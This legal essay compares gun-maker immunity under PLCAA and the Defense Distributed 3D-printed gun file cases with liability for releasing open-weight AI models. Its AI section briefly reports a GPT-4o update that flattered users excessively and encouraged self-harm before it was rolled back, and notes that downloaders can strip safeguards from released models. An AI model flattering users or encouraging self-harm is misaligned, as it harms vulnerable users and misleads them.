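# Gun-Maker Immunity and 3D-Printed Gun Files as Precedents for Open-Weight AI Release

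## The question and the legal ideas it depends on

Two areas of American gun law deal with people who distribute something that strangers may use to do harm. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Since 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, has fought federal and state officials over whether it may publish computer files for 3D-printing guns. Guns and gun files are both "dual-use", meaning that they can serve lawful or harmful ends, and the distributor does not decide how a stranger uses them.

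Some developers of artificial intelligence are now in a comparable position, because they publish their models for anyone to download. Suppose a stranger downloads one and uses it to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The law has not settled whether the developer should compensate the patients harmed, whether it should be shielded from their suits, or whether it should have been stopped from publishing the model at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, one open problem for policymakers is who should be accountable when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes.

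### What publishing a model's weights does

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers inside that function. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) gives the example of a training program that feeds the model the first five words of "The cat sat on a mat", compares the model's guess with the real last word, and changes the weights so that the next guess will be slightly better. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing.

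Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers. Users send requests and get replies, and the developer can watch for suspicious patterns, check who a customer is, change the model or cut someone off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since the developer seldom also publishes the training data and code.

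Anyone who downloads the weights and has powerful enough hardware can run the model privately, study it, train it further and share copies. A hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of a language that no large developer serves can adapt it to their needs, and outside researchers can examine its inner workings, which they generally cannot do through a developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot see who does so.

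The developer also cannot take the model back once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. A website that hosts weights can delete them, which deters casual misusers, but anyone more determined can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

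Once a model's weights are released, a court can order the developer to compensate a victim and can make the next developer more careful, but it can do little about the copies already made. This limit matters for the choice of legal rule.

### Negligence, step by step

Tort law makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Because it is mostly state law, the United States has some fifty related versions. Judges rather than legislatures developed most of its principles. Its most general claim is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the person suing (the plaintiff) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognizes.

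The textbook defendant harms someone directly, like a motorist who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian. In a third-party misuse case, someone else causes the harm by misusing what the defendant supplied. For example, a car dealer sells a car to a customer who drives it recklessly and breaks a pedestrian's leg, and the pedestrian sues the dealer.

The pedestrian must first establish duty, the legal obligation to act with reasonable caution toward others. By default, everyone owes this duty to people their activities foreseeably put at risk. But judges can decide, on public policy grounds, that a class of defendants need not take a certain precaution. They have decided, for example, that car dealers have no duty to find out whether a customer holds a valid driver's license. If the pedestrian's only complaint is that the dealer never asked for one, the case ends before reaching a jury.

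If the customer was visibly drunk, the pedestrian has a much better argument that the dealer owed a duty of care. The next question is breach, which depends on whether a reasonably careful dealer would have handed over the keys.

Causation has two parts. The pedestrian must show that the injury would not have happened without the dealer's carelessness, which is easy enough here. The pedestrian must also show proximate cause, meaning that the carelessness is connected closely enough to the injury for the law to assign responsibility. Proximate cause is often disputed in misuse cases because the driver's own wrongdoing is what lawyers call an intervening cause. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a modern trend under which such misuse frees the defendant only if it was unforeseeable. A drunk buyer's crash on the way home is easy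 to foresee. If the same buyer sobers up and uses the car in a bank robbery a year later, the dealer has a strong defense.

Damage is the simplest element in this example, since a broken leg plainly counts. A shop that lost a day's trade because the police closed the street would have a harder time, as courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial loss.

The rule about dealers and licenses comes from a passage, quoted by Ramakrishnan, in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. The passage treats retail sales of cars and firearms together, as activities that society has traditionally accepted. Its drafters accepted that some buyers of either will foreseeably misuse them, but they thought it troublesome simply to send juries every claim that a store had failed to screen its customers. They wanted judges to review the policy question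 of duty first. So foreseeable misuse does not settle a negligence case. Some courts have protected gun makers from liability for quite foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. Other courts have been more receptive to these claims, and van der Merwe and colleagues think that states could split over AI developers in much the same way.

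### Other routes to liability, and ways of closing them

Strict liability is responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and another covers sellers of defective products. Neither fits third-party misuse well. Courts typically decline to apply the rule on dangerous activities once the object has left the manufacturer's possession, and a product that a criminal misuses may have no defect at all. Ramakrishnan also objects to strict liability for every misuse of an AI model. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, a fully general strict rule would make the developer pay for the theft, though its only contribution was a good programming teacher. Ramakrishnan expects that virtually all courts would reject that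 result, and prefers negligence because it lets courts consider what the developer could reasonably have done.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. The plaintiff is often a city or a state, and the complaint concerns a general condition more than any single injury. In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun stores and 4 distributors, alleging that the industry had created a public nuisance and burdened the city's police, fire department and public hospital with extra costs (Congressional Research Service, *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, 2025).

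Legislatures can close these routes by granting immunity, which is protection from suit. An immune defendant wins even against a plaintiff who could have proved duty, breach, cause and damage. The car dealer, by contrast, wins because it owed the pedestrian no duty, so the pedestrian had no valid claim. A legislature may also make immunity conditional, so that a defendant keeps it only while meeting stated requirements.

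Congress grants immunity from state tort claims through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. To do this, it must act under a power that the Constitution gives it, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. It can displace all state law on a subject or only part of it, so the scope of the immunity depends largely on how the statute is worded.

### The two precedents

PLCAA combines immunity and preemption. It bars most claims over a third party's criminal use of a gun from federal and state courts, which removes some remedies that state law might otherwise give shooting victims. Its most contested exception, the predicate exception, lets a suit proceed if the company knowingly violated a statute on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm.

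The Defense Distributed dispute concerns the publication of gun files, including the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Federal officials first used export controls against the company's files. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The company argued that this violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal of the company's case because the complaint contained too little about the code for the judges to tell whether the First Amendment covers it. The company has asked the Supreme Court to step in, and the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on that request in early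 December 2026.

Open weights resemble gun files in form, since both are digital, cost almost nothing to copy and stay in circulation once released. But the gun-file case is between a publisher and the officials who want to restrict it, and no shooting victim is seeking damages from the company. Makers of finished guns are the closer comparison for the question of who pays, even though they sell physical objects one at a time.

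### Paying afterward, shielding, forbidding

These disputes involve three legal tools, which are easy to run together.

A liability rule makes a distributor pay after harm has occurred. It leaves the decision to publish with the developer, who has to consider the damages it might owe. Its deterrent effect is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has, and a victim may never learn that a particular model contributed to the harm.

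Under an immunity rule, the company does not have to pay damages. The loss then stays with the victim, unless the victim can recover from the criminal, who may be penniless or unknown. Immunity from civil suits does not by itself make the conduct lawful. A legislature can shield a company from private claims and still let the government license, inspect or prosecute it.

A prohibition forbids distribution, either to everyone or to people without a license. It is the only one of these tools that can keep weights out of circulation, and it must take effect before release to do so. It also blocks every beneficial use along with the harmful ones. If publication counts as speech, a prohibition faces constitutional objections that a federal immunity statute does not. The usual constitutional objection to such a statute is that Congress is intruding on the states.

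A court can reject one of these legal tools without adopting another. If it strikes down a ban on publishing, the publisher may still have to pay people whom the publication harms, and a developer that is denied immunity may still win the lawsuit. Officials also combine the tools. In July 2018, before New Jersey had its criminal statute, the state's attorney general wrote to Defense Distributed and threatened legal action under public nuisance and negligence law unless the company stopped publishing. The attorney general was using liability rules to get the effect of a prohibition. Plaintiffs in the early suits against gun makers likewise often wanted both money and court orders to change how the companies did business.

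### How much a gun precedent can settle

Strictly speaking, a precedent is an earlier decision that a court must follow, and very little gun law is a precedent for AI in that sense. PLCAA covers firearms, ammunition and their component parts, so a developer whose model helped someone commit a crime could not invoke it. New Jersey's statute covers digital instructions for printing guns and gun parts. A state court's ruling on the duties of gun makers does not bind courts in other states, and a federal appeals court binds only the lower federal courts in its own region. Judges in one region may also defer little to those in another. In the gun-file litigation, a New Jersey court refused a request, sent at the direction of the federal appeals court for Texas, to return part of the case. The Third Circuit quoted an old Supreme Court statement that courtesy between courts "persuades; but it does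 not command," and upheld the refusal.

The First Amendment part of the gun-file case applies more widely because its reasoning concerns computer code in general. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no actual or intended expressive use. Federal trial judges in that region would have to start from this rule in a dispute over AI weights if they regard weights as code. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers communicative computer code as such or only code with further signs of expressiveness. An answer would bind courts nationwide.

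Everywhere else the gun cases work by analogy. A judge facing a new kind of defendant looks for older kinds that resemble it, and the lawyers on each side argue over which resemblances matter. Legislators have more freedom, since they can copy the gun statute, alter it or ignore it, and need only ask whether the reasons for it hold for AI. Some differences between guns and AI models are obvious, but it is less obvious whether they favor developers. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a gun, which in Ramakrishnan's view makes it far harder for a developer to foresee how people will misuse it. That is a reason for leniency, but a developer that can neither foresee the misuse nor recall the model once the misuse comes to light also has more reason to test it thoroughly before publishing.

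## How courts treated suits against gun makers before 2005

Before Congress passed PLCAA in 2005, judges decided suits over the criminal misuse of guns under ordinary state tort law. Victims of gun crime and their families began suing in the 1980s, and cities followed in the late 1990s, but they usually lost. According to *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity* (2023), by the law professors Levin and Lytton, no judgment against a gun manufacturer over criminal misuse has ever survived appeal. Ramakrishnan expects ordinary state tort law to govern most AI development too until legislatures act.

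Plaintiffs have done better against gun shops than against gun makers. A shop deals directly with the buyer, and plaintiffs typically allege that it broke a federal rule at the moment of sale, which makes it easier to connect the shop to the shooting. A manufacturer usually sells to a wholesaler, which sells to a shop, so it never meets the person who fires the gun. Plaintiffs tried several legal theories to hold manufacturers liable despite that distance.

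### Strict liability

The most ambitious theory was that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities should cover the sale of handguns to the public. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that made and marketed handguns. A contractor who dynamites a hillside endangers the neighbors by the blasting itself, whereas making and selling a handgun hurts nobody until someone else misuses it.

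Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, whose volume on physical harm came out in 2010, leads to the same result. Under that section, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Armed robbers do not take reasonable care, so a risk that depends on them does not meet the definition.

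In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), decided the same year as *Burkett*, Maryland's highest court accepted a narrower form of strict liability. A robber had shot Olen Kelley, a grocery store worker, with a cheap revolver. The judges rejected strict liability for handguns in general but created a rule for "Saturday Night Specials", handguns that are cheap, badly made and easy to hide. They thought these guns nearly useless for sport or self-defense and, in a phrase that Levin and Lytton quote, "particularly attractive for criminal use". They reasoned that a company selling them ought to know that it was selling mainly to criminals, so innocent victims could recover damages from it.

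Kelley's side dropped the case before trial. In 1988 the Maryland legislature replaced the court's liability rule with a partial ban, setting up a board to decide which handguns could be sold in the state. The court's reasoning is still of interest because it answered the usual objection that the harm comes from a gun's criminal use and not from its sale. If a product has hardly any lawful use, its maker cannot easily deny responsibility for the crimes committed with it. Most guns have many lawful uses, so the argument could not have applied to many guns beyond the cheapest ones.

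### Design defects

Plaintiffs argued that even a gun that fires as intended has a defective design if its risks outweigh its benefits. California's legislature had ruled this argument out with a statute under which no gun was defective merely because its benefits did not outweigh the injuries it could cause when fired.

In 1993 a man killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower. His weapons included two semiautomatic pistols made by Navegar. Because of the statute, the survivors and victims' relatives pleaded negligence instead of defective design, and argued that Navegar should never have sold such a weapon to the general public. They also cited Navegar's advertising, which promoted the gun's "excellent resistance to fingerprints" and called it "as tough as your toughest customer".

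In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled for the gun maker. A state statute barred juries from weighing a gun's risks against its benefits, which a jury would have had to do to decide whether Navegar was negligent in selling the gun at all. The plaintiffs also relied on Navegar's advertising, but they could not show that it had influenced the killer. Because the statute decided the main point, *Merrill* is weaker evidence about ordinary tort law than it first appears. The legislature repealed the statute in 2002.

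### Negligent marketing

Other plaintiffs challenged how companies distributed guns rather than how they designed them. They came closest to winning in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, a federal case in Brooklyn brought mostly by relatives of people killed with handguns. The *Hamilton* plaintiffs argued that manufacturers supplied New York's illegal market by shipping large numbers of guns to states with weak gun laws and doing nothing to find out which distributors and shops were supplying traffickers. In 1999 a jury found several manufacturers negligent but awarded damages for only one shooting, whose victim had survived. Nobody had recovered the gun, so the court divided the damages according to each company's share of the handgun market.

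The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether state law imposed such a duty on manufacturers, and in 2001 the state judges answered that it did not. A gun used in a crime had typically passed from the manufacturer to a licensed wholesaler, a licensed shop and a first buyer, and often through several more people before the shooting. The manufacturer controlled none of them after the first sale. A duty to everyone a criminal might shoot would create an enormous number of possible plaintiffs, and the judges thought it unfair to hold one party liable for another's crimes on that scale. They also rejected dividing liability by market share, because that method was designed for identical drugs whose makers no one could identify, whereas guns differ and so did the companies' sales practices.

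The *Hamilton* judges suggested, however, that a manufacturer might owe a duty if it knew, or had reason to know, that a particular distributor was regularly selling large numbers of guns to traffickers. The plaintiffs had shown only that the industry as a whole was careless about where its guns went.

Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) provides that conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's wrongdoing. This rule concerns breach, so it does not help such plaintiffs when a court rejects their claims at the earlier step of duty, as the New York judges did. The Restatement's drafters left room for such rulings in the passage on retail sales of cars and guns described above.

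In *Ileto v. Glock* (2003), two years after *Hamilton*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim to go forward. In 1999, a gunman opened fire at a Jewish community center near Los Angeles and then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. The victims and Ileto's family alleged that Glock and other companies deliberately produced more guns than lawful buyers wanted. They said the surplus went to distributors that the companies knew or should have known were selling to people barred from owning guns. The court held that these allegations, if true, could support claims for negligence and public nuisance under California law.

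*Ileto* and *Hamilton* conflict less than their results suggest. The New York judges had a full trial record, which contained no evidence tying the manufacturers to particular traffickers. The Ninth Circuit was reviewing a dismissal, so it had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The 2005 immunity statute ended their claims against Glock before trial, so it remains unknown whether they could have proved those allegations.

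### The city lawsuits

City governments were drawn to public nuisance claims because they did not have to trace a particular gun to a particular victim. Levin and Lytton report that cities had brought more than thirty suits against the gun industry by the end of the wave that began in 1998.

Chicago, which banned handguns, filed one of the first suits. It accused suburban shops and their suppliers of knowingly feeding an illegal market in the city. Undercover police had run stings in the shops. Federal tracing data, which record where police-recovered guns were first sold, linked 57 percent of traced guns to 1.2 percent of dealers nationwide. The city argued that manufacturers could learn from these traces which shops were the problem but did nothing to restrain them.

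In *City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously ordered the case dismissed (JURIST, *Illinois Supreme Court dismisses gunmaker lawsuits*, 2004). The justices doubted that the city was relying on a public right. Unlike polluted air, which affects a community collectively, assault violates a right that each person holds separately, and the city seemed only to be adding up those individual rights. The justices also worried that if the public had a right to be free from other people's criminal misuse of lawful products, a city could sue brewers, bars and liquor stores over drunk driving, or cell phone makers over distracted drivers.

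The justices decided the case on grounds other than that doubt. Illinois courts had found a public nuisance only where the defendant had misused land or broken a law. The justices held that a city suing a heavily regulated industry must show that the defendant broke the regulations or was otherwise negligent, unless the regulations themselves are invalid. Chicago had not identified a violation by any company it was suing, so it had to show negligence. The court found that manufacturers and distributors owed the city no duty.

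The claim against the shops failed on proximate cause because the harm to Chicago was the combined result of many separate crimes by people the shops did not control. Among traced guns that had passed through the distributors Chicago sued, the median time between first sale and crime was 834 days, compared with 1,386 days for other distributors. The city offered the shorter time as evidence against the distributors it sued, but both figures show that years often passed between sale and crime, during which a gun could be resold or stolen.

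The justices also thought that a legislature, which can gather facts and hear from everyone affected, was better suited to weigh the harm that guns do against their usefulness. A Florida appeals court had said much the same when it rejected Miami-Dade County's suit, which it called an attempt to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary".

Connecticut's highest court held that Bridgeport had no standing to sue gun makers, and the Third Circuit rejected suits by Philadelphia and by Camden County in New Jersey. The Ohio Supreme Court let Cincinnati's suit proceed in 2002, but the city dropped it because of mounting costs. New York City's suit lasted until 2008, when a federal appeals court held that the immunity statute barred it.

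### Gary's case

A year before the Illinois ruling, the Indiana Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a suit much like Chicago's. Police in Gary had also run stings. One undercover officer would tell a shop clerk that he could not legally buy a gun, and a second officer would then buy one that the clerk knew was for the first. Such "straw purchases" are a standard way of getting guns to people who are not allowed to own them. Police recovered 2,136 handguns used in crimes in Gary between 1997 and 2000, and shops named in the suit had sold 764 of them. The city alleged that manufacturers knew which shops made illegal sales and kept supplying them for profit.

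In *City of Gary v. Smith & Wesson Corp* (2003), the Indiana Supreme Court allowed claims for public nuisance, negligence and negligent design to proceed. The companies had pointed out that every earlier public nuisance case in Indiana involved either land or an illegal act. The court attributed this to which cases had happened to arise. It held that a lawful business creates a nuisance if the harm it causes is so grave and foreseeable that it should not continue without at least compensating the people it injures. The court reasoned that manufacturers could raise the price of handguns to cover the full cost of selling them this way if the public was willing to pay it, and could change their methods if it was not.

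The justices also addressed how much control manufacturers have over criminal use of their guns. Indiana law already required anyone in possession of a gun to take reasonable care that it did not reach people known to be dangerous, and each company in the supply chain owes that duty while it owns the gun. A manufacturer can stop supplying a shop that it knows sells to robbers, even though it cannot supervise the robbers themselves.

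On causation, though, the Indiana Supreme Court conceded much to the industry. It held that crime is not a natural and probable consequence of a lawful gun sale, at least without further facts. Criminals also use lawfully sold guns, and an illegally sold gun may pass to a licensed owner before anyone uses it in a crime. The justices warned that Gary might face "major, perhaps insurmountable, obstacles" in proving its financial losses, but they let the case continue because the city had not yet had a chance to present evidence. They also reasoned that if money damages proved impossible to calculate, that was a reason to consider a court order against the sales practices.

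The two courts disagreed less about the facts of gun trafficking than about the proper role of judges. The Illinois justices would not extend an old doctrine to a new kind of defendant unless the legislature acted. They expressly declined to decide the case on the ground that the complaint lacked factual detail, although Illinois requires more detail than some states do. The Indiana justices thought they were applying an existing general rule, even though nobody had yet applied it to guns.

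Gary's suit never reached trial. The companies relied on both a state immunity law and PLCAA, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2018, as the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm recounts in NRA-ILA (2026). An appeals court revived it the next year, and by 2023 the two sides were exchanging evidence. In 2024 the Indiana legislature passed a bill that its backers openly aimed at Gary's suit. The law allows only the state to bring such suits and applies retroactively from August 27, 1999, which was three days before Gary sued, according to ProPublica.

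The trial judge refused to apply the new law to a case already under way. In December 2025 an appeals court overruled the judge and ordered dismissal. Indiana Public Media's *Gary's 27-year lawsuit against gun industry dies with Indiana Supreme Court decision* (2026) quotes the appeals court's explanation: "Unfair as it may appear, the legislature can legally do exactly what it did". On May 21, 2026, the Indiana Supreme Court voted four to one, without giving reasons, not to hear Gary's appeal, which ended the last of that era's city suits still active.

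### The argument over immunity in 2005

While the suits were still in the courts, the gun industry responded by persuading thirty-four state legislatures to grant some form of immunity, according to Levin and Lytton. Some of these laws stop only cities and counties from suing, while others also cover private plaintiffs. But a manufacturer that sold nationwide could still be sued in the remaining states, and an order from a court in one state might change how it did business in all of them. The defendants in Gary's suit had raised this objection, and the Indiana justices replied that they could stop supplying the few local shops known for illegal sales. To settle claims against it, Smith & Wesson agreed in 2000 to change how it designed and sold guns.

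Supporters of a federal statute told Congress that "predatory" suits could bankrupt the industry and so deprive citizens of guns they had a constitutional right to own. This worry applied even if the plaintiffs lost, because dozens of cities were suing, often naming many companies at once, and a defendant has to pay its lawyers even when it wins. Supporters also thought the suits illegitimate. In PLCAA's findings, Congress described them as resting on theories "without foundation in hundreds of years of the common law".

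Opponents replied that the bill was the real departure from tradition. One cited a letter from law professors, who warned that it would free a single industry from responsibility for the foreseeable results of its negligence. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a gun-control group's guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, notes that there was no evidence in 2005 that any gun company had filed for bankruptcy because of the pending suits. Levin and Lytton, who are not campaigning for the suits, are also skeptical of the bankruptcy claim. Manufacturers had by then faced hundreds of cases and absorbed the costs. The settlements they list from those years were not ruinous. In 2004 the insurer of the rifle maker Bushmaster paid $550,000 to end claims over the sniper shootings around Washington, D.C., without admitting liability.

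The best argument against immunity is that courts were already rejecting weak claims under ordinary tort law. Judges dismissed most cases before trial. In a case tried in Brooklyn in 1998, the jury found for the defendants because it thought the link between the manufacturer's distribution practices and the shooting was too weak. The next Brooklyn jury was more favorable to the plaintiffs, but its verdict was overturned on appeal.

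Courts were slow to filter out these suits, however, and their rulings were becoming less predictable. Courts in Ohio and Indiana, as well as the Ninth Circuit, let claims against manufacturers proceed in 2002 and 2003. The industry's past victories were therefore a poor guide to its future legal exposure, and opioid litigation later showed how quickly such a record can change. Drug makers won nearly all the early suits over addiction, but plaintiffs gathered more evidence and improved their legal theories, and the companies eventually paid billions of dollars. Levin and Lytton find this example somewhat reassuring, because an industry with steady customers can usually settle and adjust. But gun makers are much smaller than the big drug companies and might have found a settlement of that size harder to survive.

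The same trend supports the case against immunity. If courts were starting to find some of the claims sound, a statute barring them would block good cases as well as bad ones. Supporters pointed to the bill's exceptions and answered that it would stop only suits that tried to make companies pay for the crimes of people they did not control, and that companies that had broken the law themselves could still be sued.

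## What the 2005 immunity statute bars and what it permits

PLCAA forbids anyone to bring a "qualified civil liability action" in federal or state court. Most disputes are about the statute's definitions, which appear in full in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. A qualified civil liability action is a civil or administrative proceeding against a manufacturer or seller of guns or ammunition, or against a trade association, over harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of the product. The bar applies whether the plaintiff wants money, a fine or a court order. It covers governments as well as private people, so neither a city like Chicago nor a shooting victim can bring such an action. It does not apply to criminal prosecutions.

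Judges usually ask first whether a suit meets the statute's definition and, if it does, then ask whether one of six exceptions allows it to continue.

### Which companies have protection

A gun manufacturer qualifies for immunity only if it is in the business of making the product and holds a federal firearms license. Gun importers and dealers also need a license, but ammunition sellers don't, because federal law lets people sell ammunition without one. A trade association qualifies if at least two of its members are manufacturers or sellers.

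In *Ileto*, the suit over the 1999 shootings near Los Angeles, the Ninth Circuit held in 2009 that PLCAA protected Glock's American company but not China North, a foreign manufacturer also named in the suit, because China North had no license. China North argued that it also sold ammunition, which requires no license. According to Everytown Law, the judges rejected this argument because the plaintiffs were suing over guns and the ammunition business was coincidental.

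Some companies used to sell kits of unfinished parts from which a buyer could build an untraceable gun at home. Many of them said that a kit was not a firearm, so they needed no license. In a California case, *Tretta v. Osman*, the court refused one of these sellers immunity under PLCAA, partly because it had no license. A man legally barred from having guns had ordered and assembled the seller's kit, and his underage son used the gun to shoot five students at a high school, killing two.

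In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule under which many kits count as firearms. Most kit makers now need a license, which lets them claim immunity. But in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that officials could not enforce two provisions of that rule against the plaintiffs, according to All3DP's *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun*. Any plaintiff who relied on the ruling to sell kits without a license would give up PLCAA's protection.

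Congress could define the protected group this way because gun licensing already existed. To give AI developers similar immunity, legislators would have to create a license or choose another test for who qualifies.

### Which products count

A "qualified product" is a firearm, including its frame or receiver (the core part that houses the firing mechanism), ammunition, or a "component part" of either. It must also have traveled in interstate or foreign commerce. The statute does not define "component part", but most judges who have considered the term take it to mean something the gun needs to work, rather than an accessory.

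Magazines, the detachable containers that hold cartridges and feed them into a gun, are hard to classify on this test. A Nevada trial judge held in 2022 that a 100-round magazine was an accessory because the gun could fire without it, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. In 2025 a Kentucky trial judge reached the same conclusion in a suit over a mass shooting at a Louisville bank. The judge also classed the gun's sight and grip as accessories but found the magazine harder to classify. In July 2026 the magazine's manufacturer, Magpul (2026), argued that this early ruling did not bind the court and stressed that it was a licensed company that had sold a legal product to a licensed distributor.

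In *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (October 28, 2026), Tom Knighton of the gun-rights site Bearing Arms reported another defeat for the industry, a judge's ruling that magazines fall outside the statute.

A weakness of these rulings is that a semiautomatic rifle without a magazine fires only once before the shooter must load the next cartridge by hand, which is not how the rifle is meant to work. A New York appeals court took a broader view in 2025, in a case about a lock designed to stop a rifle from accepting detachable magazines. The lock replaced the magazine release button. The court counted the button as a component even though the rifle could fire a single shot without it, so it counted the lock as one too. A federal judge in Nevada had earlier said that an installed bump stock, which lets a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, is a component because it replaces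 the ordinary stock.

### What counts as misuse

Murder and armed robbery plainly qualify as criminal misuse. "Unlawful misuse" is broader and includes any violation of a statute, ordinance or regulation on the use of the product. A federal judge in Texas applied the term to rubber bullets that Dallas police had fired to control a crowd. The injured people had separately accused the officers of violating their civil rights, which helped the companies that made and sold the bullets because it implied that the police had used them unlawfully.

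PLCAA does not apply if nobody misused a gun unlawfully, so owners of Sig Sauer's P320 pistol could sue over allegations that it fired without anyone pulling the trigger. In a case that involved no shooting, San Francisco's district attorney accused several gun-kit companies of misleading customers about whether their products were legal. The judge held that PLCAA did not bar the case because the relief it sought did not result from anyone's misuse of a gun.

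Courts have held that PLCAA can protect a company even when its own carelessness contributed to a shooting. Plaintiffs have argued otherwise because the statute's list of purposes refers to harm "solely caused" by criminals. But the word "solely" does not appear in the definition of barred suits, and Congress would have had no reason to write exceptions for particular kinds of fault if any fault by the company took a suit outside that definition.

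### The six exceptions

Even when an exception lifts the federal bar, the plaintiff still needs a valid claim under some other law, usually state tort law. Everytown Law's *Is Your Lawsuit a Qualified Civil Liability Action?* lists a 2013 Missouri case against a store that had sold ammunition and magazines used in a mass shooting. The appeals court found that an exception applied but rejected the claim under Missouri law. The state's highest court later disavowed part of that ruling.

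The first exception applies to a supplier convicted of transferring a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a serious crime. Suppose a customer tells a dealer that he wants a pistol to shoot his brother-in-law. If the dealer sells him the pistol, the customer shoots and injures the brother-in-law, and a jury convicts the dealer for the sale, the brother-in-law can sue the dealer.

The second exception covers two kinds of negligence by sellers. Negligent entrustment means supplying a gun to someone who the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously, and who then does. In 2012 a Missouri mother phoned a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold her one anyway, and she killed her father with it. The Missouri Supreme Court let the mother's claim proceed. Negligence per se means that a court treats breaking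 a safety law as carelessness in itself, as it might if a shop sold a handgun to a minor who then shot someone. Because this exception is for sellers, it does little to help plaintiffs sue manufacturers.

The third exception, called the predicate exception, covers knowing violations of sales and marketing laws. One of the statute's examples is a dealer who helps a buyer make a false statement that bears on whether the sale is legal. The next section discusses the main dispute in PLCAA litigation, which has been how far this exception extends beyond gun-specific laws.

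The fourth exception allows suits for breach of contract or warranty, such as a hunter's claim that a new rifle jams and the manufacturer will not repair it. Few such suits involve a crime, so most would fall outside the statute anyway. The fifth allows suits over defective guns. The sixth allows the U.S. Attorney General to enforce the main federal gun laws, for example against a manufacturer that leaves serial numbers off its guns.

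Another clause preserves the right of people under 17 to recover damages, but only in suits that already fit one of the first five exceptions, so it appears to add little. Congress did not adopt an amendment that would have exempted suits over injuries to children.

The statute has no general exception for ordinary negligence. A manufacturer that carelessly keeps supplying a shop linked to many trafficked guns is protected unless the case fits one of the narrower exceptions. Senator Carl Levin proposed an amendment to let plaintiffs sue over gross negligence or recklessness. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier versions of the bill included it but the final law did not.

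### Defective guns and the "sole proximate cause"

Much like ordinary product law, the exception for defects lets a plaintiff sue over an injury that results directly from a defect in a gun's design or manufacture when someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. But if the gun fired because of a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense", that act "shall be considered the sole proximate cause" of the harm.

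In ordinary tort law, an injury can have several proximate causes. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian and the car's brakes were also defective, a jury may hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible. PLCAA takes that decision away from the jury when the shooter's deliberate act is a crime. The law then treats that act as the sole proximate cause, even if a better gun design would have prevented the death.

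The effect is clearest in accidents. In March 2016 a 14-year-old in Pennsylvania pulled the trigger of a pistol he thought was unloaded because its magazine was out. A round was still in the chamber, and it killed his 13-year-old friend, J.R. Gustafson. A juvenile court found that the boy had committed involuntary manslaughter. J.R.'s parents sued the manufacturer, Springfield Armory, and the store that sold the gun, alleging a defective design and inadequate warnings. Some pistols have a mechanism that stops them from firing when the magazine is out.

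In *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc.* (2025), the parents argued that a juvenile's misdeed should not count as a criminal offense under the exception. Justice Mundy wrote for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that PLCAA barred the suit. The boy had pulled the trigger deliberately, although he had not meant to shoot anyone.

The clause can also apply when the shooter was never charged with a crime. In 2025 the Kansas Supreme Court applied it to an uncharged young man whose gun went off in a car while he was trying to take it apart, wounding a passenger. The court reasoned that firing a gun on a public road was a crime. A very young shooter may fall outside the clause. When a three-year-old in California shot his father, a police officer, with the father's service pistol, an appeals court let the suit against Glock continue.

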